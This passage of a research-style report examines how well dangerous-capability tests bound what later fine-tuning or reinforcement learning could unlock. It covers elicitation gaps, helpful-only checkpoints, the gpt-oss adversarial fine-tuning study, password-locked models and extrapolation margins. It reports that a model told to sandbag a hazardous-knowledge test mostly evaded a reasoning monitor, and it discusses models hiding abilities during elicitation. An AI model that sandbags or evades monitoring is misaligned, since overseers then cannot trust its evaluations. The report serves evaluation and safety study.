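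| Entropy before reinforcement learning | Very low | Rank correlation 0.69 for one 3-billion-weight model (Aphale and Liu) | Misjudged one checkpoint; danger levels don't carry over to other models |
| Pretraining loss | Low | Rank correlation 0.93–0.99 in chess (Shen and colleagues) | Wrong in over 60% of pairs when objectives and data differed, with SFT as the later stage (Zeng and colleagues) |
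| Classifier combining five early measurements | Fine-tuning about 30 other models | Right in 73–75% of pairs (Zeng and colleagues) | No test with reinforcement learning; wrong in a quarter of pairs |
| Preference for answers that meet a rubric | Moderate; thousands of long answer pairs | Correlation above 0.90 with instruction-tuned results (Li and colleagues) | Only three models tested with reinforcement learning; some scores below chance |
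| Agent skills in base-model form | Moderate | Closer to SWE-bench Verified results than general tests (*APTBench*) | Weaker with very long inputs; no controlled post-training |
| Gains in an existing run from the same starting model | Low if a trained checkpoint exists, otherwise a full run | Correlation 0.52 and 0.34 with a new run's gains on individual problems (Duan) | Unavailable for a new base model; gains differ between starting models |

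## What a dangerous-capability test before fine-tuning can and cannot show

A developer choosing between models can often rely on a rough predictor, but an evaluator testing for dangerous abilities has to judge the limits of what one particular model could do. A test run before fine-tuning measures a version that few people will ever use, and later training may change the result.

### Success and failure as evidence

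A model that turns a software flaw into a working attack during a test has that ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the evaluator may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or a version that refuses to help. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat test results as lower bounds. They argue that current methods cannot establish an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also calls its results a lower bound and says that further prompting, fine-tuning and longer runs could reveal more.

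The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test found and what better elicitation would have found. Let S(θ, e) be the score of model θ under elicitation method e, which may include further training. Let T be the methods the evaluator tried and A the methods available to whoever might later cause harm. Then

elicitation gap = max S(θ, e) over e in A − max S(θ, e) over e in T

A test run before fine-tuning measures only the dangerous capability the model has at that point. If that capability is already dangerously high, the evaluator can stop testing. If it is low, it could still be high after fine-tuning.

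A model's failure on the test would be good evidence against misuse if evaluators were at least as good as any attacker at eliciting its capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because evaluators can use versions without safety training and can fine-tune them. They doubt that current evaluations achieve it, and evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

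Successes need checking too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI suspects that such recall inflated the score. But Astra did much better than its predecessor on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, and it found two that nobody had reported, so recall alone doesn't explain the result.

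### Where the gap comes from

Refusals are the easiest source to measure. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63.3%, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When the company counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refused or incomplete ones. Counting all 16 as correct probably overstates Astra's ability, but leaving them out would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the warning level.

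The usual remedy is to test a helpful-only version, which follows instructions but has no training to refuse harmful requests. This version can still score lower than the standard model. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test of which viruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and Astra scored 0.42. A helpful-only version is trained separately, so it can lose some ability along with the refusals.

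Prompts and tools can make a much larger difference. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Anyone with ordinary access to a model can make this kind of improvement after its release.

Task-specific fine-tuning trains a model on the dangerous task itself or on something close to it. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate risk when they don't test versions fine-tuned this way. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and its public reports didn't make clear whether it was following through. OpenAI later fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models adversarially. A commenter whose team helped start dangerous-capability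 testing in 2022 recalled warning that the testing would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

Further large-scale reinforcement learning is the hardest source to allow for, because a test run before it can detect no capability at all. Qu's Gemma model, for example, never solved a test problem before reinforcement learning and solved almost half of them afterwards. Few attackers could afford to repeat a leading developer's post-training, but the developer will normally do that training itself, so this source matters most when the tested model is an early checkpoint.

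### METR's measurement of post-training gains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured part of the gap in 2024. It tested versions of GPT-4, which is now long outdated, on 195 tasks in 12 families. The tasks included repairing servers, building a simple web service and answering questions that required web research. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which was enough for its performance to level off.

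| Version of GPT-4 and scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model, simple scaffold, worked examples in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release, same simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

The best scaffold had more tools and proposed eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it. It suggested more tentatively that a competently fine-tuned model is hard to improve dramatically.

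Both numbers have weaknesses. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It also included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one of their tasks, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Most of the tasks were harmless, and developers may have left more room for improvement on dangerous ones.

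Later work supports the first conclusion better than the second. Qin and colleagues found that other base models also score close to zero on SWE-bench Verified in its usual form, but that some solve many tasks when the test is presented as a text log to continue. Part of GPT-4's low base score may therefore have come from the format. A new scaffold produced the jump from 5% to 71% on memory flaws in a model that OpenAI had already post-trained, which is evidence against treating 8 points as a typical limit. METR also ran its experiment before developers made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a large part of post-training, so it didn't measure how much that training would add.

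### What rank reversals add

Expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, takes far more work than an automated test. So do uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. If evaluators use early scores to choose which models receive these tests, an unreliable ranking can lead them to skip a model that would become one of the most capable after reinforcement learning.

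The five versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base that Tang and colleagues trained can serve as an example, although the skill tested was mathematics. Suppose a score of 60 marked the start of serious danger. All five versions scored well below that before reinforcement learning. An evaluator with the budget to study only one version in depth would have picked the early leader. Even if that study had included the full reinforcement learning, the leader would have finished at 58.3, just under the threshold. The version that had looked least promising crossed it, at 61.1.

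This error differs from ordinary under-elicitation because the evaluator elicited the chosen model as well as possible and still drew the wrong conclusion about the group. A safety margin on the tested model helps only if it also covers how much more the untested models could improve.

A comparison with an older model can fail in the same way. Suppose an older model was safe after post-training, and a new one has a lower score before it. The difference between their final scores is

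new final − old final = (new early − old early) + (new gain − old gain)

The early test measures a model's capability before reinforcement learning, but not how much the model will gain from it. In the comparison by Runwal and colleagues, Mistral-7B started behind Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics but overtook it by gaining 14.7 points more, so its early deficit did not guarantee that it would stay behind. Those two models had the same reinforcement learning data, but a new model often gets a newer and longer training recipe than the old one did, which makes its gain harder to predict.

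Comparing finished models avoids most of this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company had tested three weeks earlier. In biology, Opus 5.5 was only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, and it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept the older model below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 5.5 as it stood in September 2026. Anthropic would need new evidence if it trained the model further or if someone found a way around those weaknesses.

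A large advance may also go unnoticed in a series of small ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November model stayed below the threshold for novel weapons. But he expects someone will eventually overcome these models' failures, and he doubts the current method will detect the change in advance. Some teams in Anthropic's biology exercise had trouble with the software around the model, so their results may have understated what it could do with better tools.

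### Whether to test base models at all

The main argument for testing base models is that post-training may hide an ability without removing it. Imagine a chess program whose trainers reward it for keeping games close but penalise it for winning. It would lose every game, and its record would be a poor measure of how well it could play. Similarly, a model trained to refuse questions about weapons may still be able to answer them, so testing it before that training seems a sensible precaution.

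A second reason is that some abilities that come mostly from pretraining might be easiest to see when the model only has to continue a text. For example, pretraining data contains many chess games in standard notation, and a base model may play better by continuing such a record than by discussing moves in a chat.

Critics reply that the chess analogy doesn't fit the abilities that matter most for many threats. Developers want their models to be good at programming and long tasks, so post-training strengthens those skills instead of hiding them. Judging by METR's 5% figure, base models do badly on such tasks even with worked examples in the prompt. For subjects where developers train models to refuse, the critics expect a little fine-tuning to undo the effect. They would test a helpful-only model trained to perform as well as possible. One supporter of base-model tests accepted that such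 a model would probably score higher, but worried that creating it would be dangerous.

The chess example also shows a limit of testing only the base model. If the program gets better at chess while it learns to lose, neither the early test nor its later games would show how strong it has become. Post-training could similarly strengthen a dangerous ability while teaching the model not to display it.

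Some evidence suggests that current models can hide abilities on request. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI did not report Astra doing this unprompted in these tests, but concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried. Fine-tuning can help bring out a hidden ability when people have good examples to train on, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that no such examples exist for abilities beyond those of human experts.

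The critics have the stronger argument about what should decide a release. A base model's failure at an agent task is almost no evidence of safety, and its failure at a knowledge test is only somewhat better evidence. Its successes are still useful evidence, because they come early and post-training is unlikely to erase the capability completely. A base model that already gives dangerous help is a reason to tighten security before more capable versions exist.

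### Which versions developers test

Recent tests by Anthropic and OpenAI mostly follow the critics' advice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes tests on several checkpoints. The table lists the versions used in the biological tests of that model and of GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Version |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, expert red teaming | Generally an earlier helpful-only checkpoint |
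| Mythos 5.1, automated tests on known weapons | Several scores from the earlier helpful-only checkpoint |
| Mythos 5.1, automated tests on novel weapons | Final version |
| Astra, tests of help for novices | Version with safety training, with scores adjusted for refusals |
| Astra, tests of novel biological design | Version with safety training, plus a helpful-only version in three of four tests |

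Anthropic used the helpful-only checkpoint because refusals would have lowered the scores. That checkpoint still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, which Anthropic judged too few to affect its conclusions. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says it ran all these evaluations on the final version. The two descriptions conflict, and the more detailed one is probably right.

The difference matters because the most informative tests, which involved human experts, used a model that had not finished training. Anthropic calls the earlier checkpoint representative, and the automated tests on the final version might detect a late change in capabilities. But those tests cover narrower skills, such as designing RNA sequences, and would not necessarily detect an improvement in scientific judgment, which Anthropic's experts named as one of the model's main weaknesses.

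Testing both the helpful-only and fully trained versions of a model can separate ability from willingness. In Anthropic's July 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5, the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an online influence campaign by itself, while the fully trained version refused. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored within Anthropic's range for concern on a similar test. Anthropic considered that result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets.

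Earlier practice was less thorough. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely tested models both with and without safety measures. Google DeepMind's published dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safety measures, although Google let customers fine-tune that version on unrestricted data. A customer could therefore have removed its refusals and obtained a model that the published tests did not cover. Meta reported its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without saying which version it had tested, and DeepSeek and Alibaba published no details of comparable tests.

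### Rules on elicitation and retesting

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Bowen and colleagues quote its second draft, which would have made developers compare a model's risk with and without safety measures. Signatories to the final Code, published in July 2025, commit to eliciting a model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods. The Code also calls for a safety margin for abilities the tests missed and for improvements after the assessment.

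The same Code relaxes some duties, including outside evaluation, for models that are similarly safe to an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Rank reversals are a reason to apply this condition only to models that have finished post-training. Other conditions, which concern known differences between the models, should identify some cases that the benchmark scores do not reveal.

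Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints, then bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The trend is useful because a steep rise between checkpoints suggests that further training would increase capability more. The company may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. This saves effort and carries little risk if the company compares finished models to decide which ones advance the frontier, but relying on early scores is riskier.

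Both companies handle uncertainty mainly by applying safeguards before they are sure that a model needs them. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, though it says it is hard to be fully confident either way. OpenAI rates Astra "High" in biology as a precaution, after three of four tests exceeded their warning levels. This caution provides a margin in case testers failed to elicit a model's full abilities, but the size of the margin is a matter of judgment and isn't directly tied to how much later training might add.

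Barnett and Thiergart object that developers who rely on a margin assume they will see weaker warning signs some time before a dangerous ability appears. If one advance in training or elicitation produces both at once, developers have no time to react. The delayed gains in small models, where success stayed at zero until reinforcement learning found a few solutions, show how this could happen, though nobody has demonstrated it for a dangerous ability.

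### What outside evaluators can see

Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safety measures in place. Anyone who tests a public release still faces this problem. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who ran Claude Fable 5 on a set of long agent tasks reported refusals on about 35% of them. The system switched to a weaker model partway through, so a score for the whole set mixed two models. Anthropic invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for a version with fewer restrictions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Evaluators who use that version get fewer refusals, but they can still test only a finished model.

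Selected evaluators get more access to models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, a helpful-only checkpoint and two versions with safeguards. When rebuilding biological AI models from research papers, the helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of published performance, compared with 69% for OpenAI's previous model. Anthropic also gives some outside testers versions with safety training, versions without it, or both.

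Lack of time can limit a test as much as the choice of model version. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and ran five tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. It did not check whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its agent tests of how well Astra can be monitored. Short tests leave little time to build new tools and even less to fine-tune the model.

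An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By then a developer has usually done most of the post-training, so the government would test something close to the finished model. Testing this late largely avoids the problem that early scores poorly predict final capability, but it leaves little time to act on a bad result. It also misses the effects of training after release, which can be substantial, as it was for Olmo 3.

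Evaluators who work inside a company could follow a model for longer. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. If that access extends to models in training, METR could compare checkpoints and see how much each stage adds. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Whether they can study a model before and after reinforcement learning depends on the scope set in each agreement.

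## How evaluators can bound what later training might unlock

Evaluators can do some of the later training themselves, targeting the dangerous ability, and measure how far the model's score rises. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in 2025, and at least one developer of a newer open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download) has run a similar test. The result is a much better guide to what a model could become than an ordinary test score, but it is an upper bound only under certain assumptions about who will train the model and how.

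### Lower bounds, estimates and upper bounds

Evaluators want to know the highest score that anyone could get from a model with the methods available to them. In the notation of the previous section, this is the maximum of S(θ, e) over all the methods in A. A test can produce three kinds of evidence about it:

- A lower bound is a score that the maximum cannot be below. Any genuine success gives one.
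- An estimate is a best guess at the maximum, which may be too high or too low.
- An upper bound is a score that the maximum cannot exceed.

For most tests, the only certain upper bound is a perfect score, which is no help. As the previous section explained, evaluators can set a tighter bound, but it holds only if they elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as any attacker could. The procedure below is mostly an attempt to make that condition believable.

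### The steps

1. Name who might train the model further, and with what data, skill and compute.
2. Give the evaluators at least the same means.
3. Train the model towards the ability of concern.
4. Measure the ability at several points in training, with good prompts and tools.
5. Add a margin for whatever the evaluators did not try.
6. Decide in advance what will trigger a new test.

The developer of a closed model usually does any further training, so evaluators can take the data and compute figures from its plans for the next run. Many more people and organizations could further train an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI, divides them into four groups: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers, who can do light fine-tuning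 on one machine; professional teams, who can retrain the whole model; and well-resourced actors, who have money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's.

These groups also affect one another, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. An evaluator worried about amateurs therefore also has to consider what experts might publish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the systematic description of potential attackers underexplored, so evaluators often rely on rough assumptions for this first step.

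The compute assumption is particularly unreliable. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that an attacker sees the released weights before deciding how long to train, so a model that resists a fixed amount of harmful fine-tuning may not resist more.

### The gpt-oss study

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) followed most of these steps for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models that OpenAI was preparing to release. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. This attacker could do substantial post-training but not build a comparable model from scratch.

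The researchers started from a nearly final checkpoint and used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. They trained one version solely to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They also tried to raise the model's capability directly, with one run on biology questions, where it could browse the web, and another on cybersecurity exercises.

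OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below o3, it was probably below "High" too. OpenAI also compared it with DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models of the time.

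| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
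| Average of four outside tests by SecureBio | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek with browsing |

Part of the improvement came from removing refusals. On the long written answers, the original model scored about zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert level of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had added training data to address that weakness.

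The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't show which of the four models would have been most capable after equal training.

Training on cybersecurity improved the model's scores much less. The researchers trained it on 264 exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on that test rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the cybersecurity tests. In five larger simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and other ways of raising the model's performance added at most four points.

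Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches. More security exercises did little to fix these, but a developer's next round of general agent training might. The study is therefore better evidence about narrow training by an attacker than about broad training by a developer.

The cybersecurity work also includes an extrapolation. To estimate how many attempts the model would need to reach a given success rate, the researchers fitted

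pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α allows for repeated attempts failing on the same problems. If α is 1, this is the simple formula for independent attempts. A smaller α makes extra attempts less useful. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional exercises at 367 attempts. This is an estimate, since the true number could be higher or lower, and the researchers themselves call the method naive.

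### The release decision and its weak points

OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

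The scores are an upper bound only for attackers whose methods and data were no better than OpenAI's. Its reinforcement learning methods were probably hard to match in 2025, but its training sets were small and its tools fairly simple. The researchers also did no further pretraining, which an attacker might use to restore missing biology data. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before pretraining gpt-oss. However, gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction, which is indirect evidence that restoring the data would bring no quick gain.

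METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. Under OpenAI's rules for the review, each had to be possible within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR counted eight, including five of the six it had marked as urgent. It considered the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the fine-tuned model came to them.

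METR's review also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights, in which case the bound would no longer hold.

The study started from a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, so the researchers expected only targeted improvements. The same procedure would be far more expensive for a base model because an evaluator would first have to reproduce most of the developer's post-training. Without it, a short run might produce too few successes for the model to learn from.

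### Tests of newer models

Thinking Machines followed a similar approach for its Inkling models. The company reasons in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals are not a durable safeguard once people can customise the weights, so it fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to assess the risk. An NVIDIA model page describes versions with refusals suppressed to estimate latent capability. Removing refusals is only the first half of what Wallace and colleagues did, and it does not measure what training on the dangerous subject might add.

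Developers can also support a release by comparing the model with its rivals. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam, the company's first open-weight model, as "Limited" in four areas of severe risk, meaning that it does not materially expand the threats relative to comparable open models. In biology, Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models at their recommended settings. Beam scored highest on a test of practical work with human pathogens, at 61%, but four others were within one point, and all 13 exceeded the expert reference of 31%.

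This kind of comparison is reasonable evidence about what a release adds immediately, but it does not bound what later training might add. For Beam that could be a lot, because Reflection reports that the model's scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning and showed no sign of levelling off.

Another weakness of relative ratings is that total risk can grow a great deal without any single release looking dangerous, if every developer shows only that its model is not much riskier than the last one. Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about this and recommend also assessing absolute or cumulative risk.

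### When evaluators can stand in for attackers

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines the assumption behind all these tests. It treats evaluators doing elicitation as substitutes for the people who might misuse a model. Whether the substitution works depends on labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more of both than all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model.

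Labour and skill are probably not enough when the gain depends on reinforcement learning. Small choices about practice problems, prompts or length limits determined success or failure in several of the experiments described earlier. A skilled team that does one run could miss a combination that one of many less skilled groups finds by chance. Evaluators can reduce this risk by doing several runs on different data, though each run adds to the cost.

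Redwood also doubts that training a model to imitate human examples will always bring out its full ability, because the model's best strategy may not resemble a human one. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. An agent trained to copy the humans might lose a habit that works well for it. Expert examples are also expensive, and they don't exist for tasks beyond human ability.

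Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems because the model can find its own strategies. But there may be too many possible strategies to search, and human graders may fail to recognise good work on tasks beyond their own ability. A model might also underperform during elicitation, which would weaken the bound.

The argument assumes that the model and the methods people use with it stay the same. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can roughly meet this assumption by repeating the test as methods improve, and can restrict the model if the result gets worse. Once the weights are public, anyone can apply a training method developed after the test. Redwood thinks a developer probably can't build a team that can substitute for the whole machine learning research community. A bound on an open-weight release therefore becomes less reliable every year, even if it was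 correct at first.

### Checking the method on a known hidden ability

Evaluators can check an elicitation method on a model whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and compared the results with the model's score with the password to see how much each method had missed.

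Supervised fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability in programming and mathematics, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject usually unlocked ability in other subjects too. Locked models trained on weaker answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama but often remained far below their real level, however many examples the researchers used. This supports Redwood's concern about tasks where nobody can supply good examples.

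The researchers also tried reinforcement learning in which the only signal was whether each answer was correct. This recovered most of the model's ability to program and to explain faults in code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model too weak to find many correct solutions. When the locked model produced random text, it gave no correct answers to reinforce. If reinforcement learning fails to elicit an ability, that is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent, unless the model succeeded at least occasionally.

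It is doubtful that artificially hidden capabilities resemble real latent ones. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to do the tasks well and then hid the ability, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In a simpler experiment, they built the password into very small models from the start of training. Unlocking those models took two to four times as many examples, but it eventually worked on all of them.

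Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a method's success on an easily unlocked model is little evidence that it will work on harder cases, and they have built test models that are harder to unlock. Researchers still use password-locked models. For example, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses them and adds a version trained further to make the ability harder to recover.

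The test has a more basic limit for predicting the effect of later training, because a password-locked model already has the ability and the right prompt would reveal it. Greenblatt and colleagues say their test doesn't cover abilities that new tools or very large fine-tuning runs might add. An evaluator can use it to reject a poor elicitation method, but a method that passes may still miss abilities that another thousand steps of reinforcement learning would teach.

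### Extrapolating to a larger budget

Evaluators often lack the resources to train a model as much as its developer later will, but they can train it by several smaller amounts and extend the trend. Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 on a dangerous-capability test, and a score of 60 would be a serious concern. The evaluators train it with 1, 2 and 4 units of training and measure scores of 28, 34 and 42, each accurate to about two points. They want to know the score at 40 units, ten times the most they tried.

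They use the S-shaped curve from earlier in its simplest form (B = 1):

score(C) = 20 + (A − 20) · C / (C + C_mid)

C is the training budget, and A and C_mid are again the ceiling and the halfway point. Three quite different ceilings fit the measurements to within two points:

| Ceiling A | C_mid | Score at 1 | Score at 2 | Score at 4 | Score at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
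| 76 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 42 | 69 |
| 100 | 10 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 84 |

The middle curve fits best and gives an estimate of 69. To allow for the highest ceiling, the evaluators need to add 15 points to that estimate, which puts the bound 42 points above the best score they measured. The lowest ceiling would keep the model below 60 however long it was trained, but the evaluators can't rule out the other two ceilings from the data.

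More precise testing at the same budgets would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from how far the evaluators extrapolate. If the scores were accurate to one point, the evaluators could reject the ceiling of 50, but the ceiling of 100 would still fit and the margin would stay the same. Another run with 16 units would be more useful, because the three curves predict 47, 61 and 69 there.

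Even 84 is not a true upper bound. If the evaluators also let the steepness of the curve vary, some curves that fit the data go higher. A better training method could change the curve altogether. The approach fails if the early scores are all zero, since there is no trend to extend.

### Fixed margins and repeated tests

A simpler policy is to add the same margin every time. With a margin of 10 points, the evaluators would assume the invented model could reach 52 and conclude that it stays below 60. But two of the three curves pass 60 well before 40 units, at budgets of 10 and 15. A fixed margin is easy to apply and hard to dismiss after a bad result, but it doesn't depend on how much more training the model will get.

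Testing at fixed intervals allows a smaller margin, because the margin only has to cover the gain before the next test. Suppose the evaluators test again whenever the training budget doubles. On the steepest of the three curves, a doubling adds at most about 14 points. A model that scores 42 at 4 units could therefore reach about 56 at 8 units, so the developer can continue to 8. If the model then scores 52, as the middle curve predicts, it could reach about 66 by the next test, so training should stop until the developer has stronger safeguards.

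| Method | Result for the invented model | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best measured score | 42 | Lower bound, apart from measurement error |
| Fixed margin of 10 points | 52 | Upper bound only if later training adds no more than 10 points |
| Extrapolation to 40 units | 69, with a range from 49 to 84 | Estimate |
| Test at each doubling, with a margin of 14 | 56 until the next test | Upper bound only if a doubling adds no more than 14 points |
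| Highest possible score | 100 | True upper bound |

Evaluators who schedule tests by compute alone can miss a sudden improvement in method. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in the training data, post-training methods, model design, tools or form of release. Evaluators can do both, testing at regular intervals to catch gradual gains and again after each such change.

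Repeated tests protect people only if someone can act on the results. The developer of a closed model can pause training or restrict access. After an open-weight release, a bad result is only a warning, so the safety margin has to cover everything that might happen later. A staged release lets the developer keep control for longer. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it to more users through its own service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, so until then it could still have decided not to publish them.
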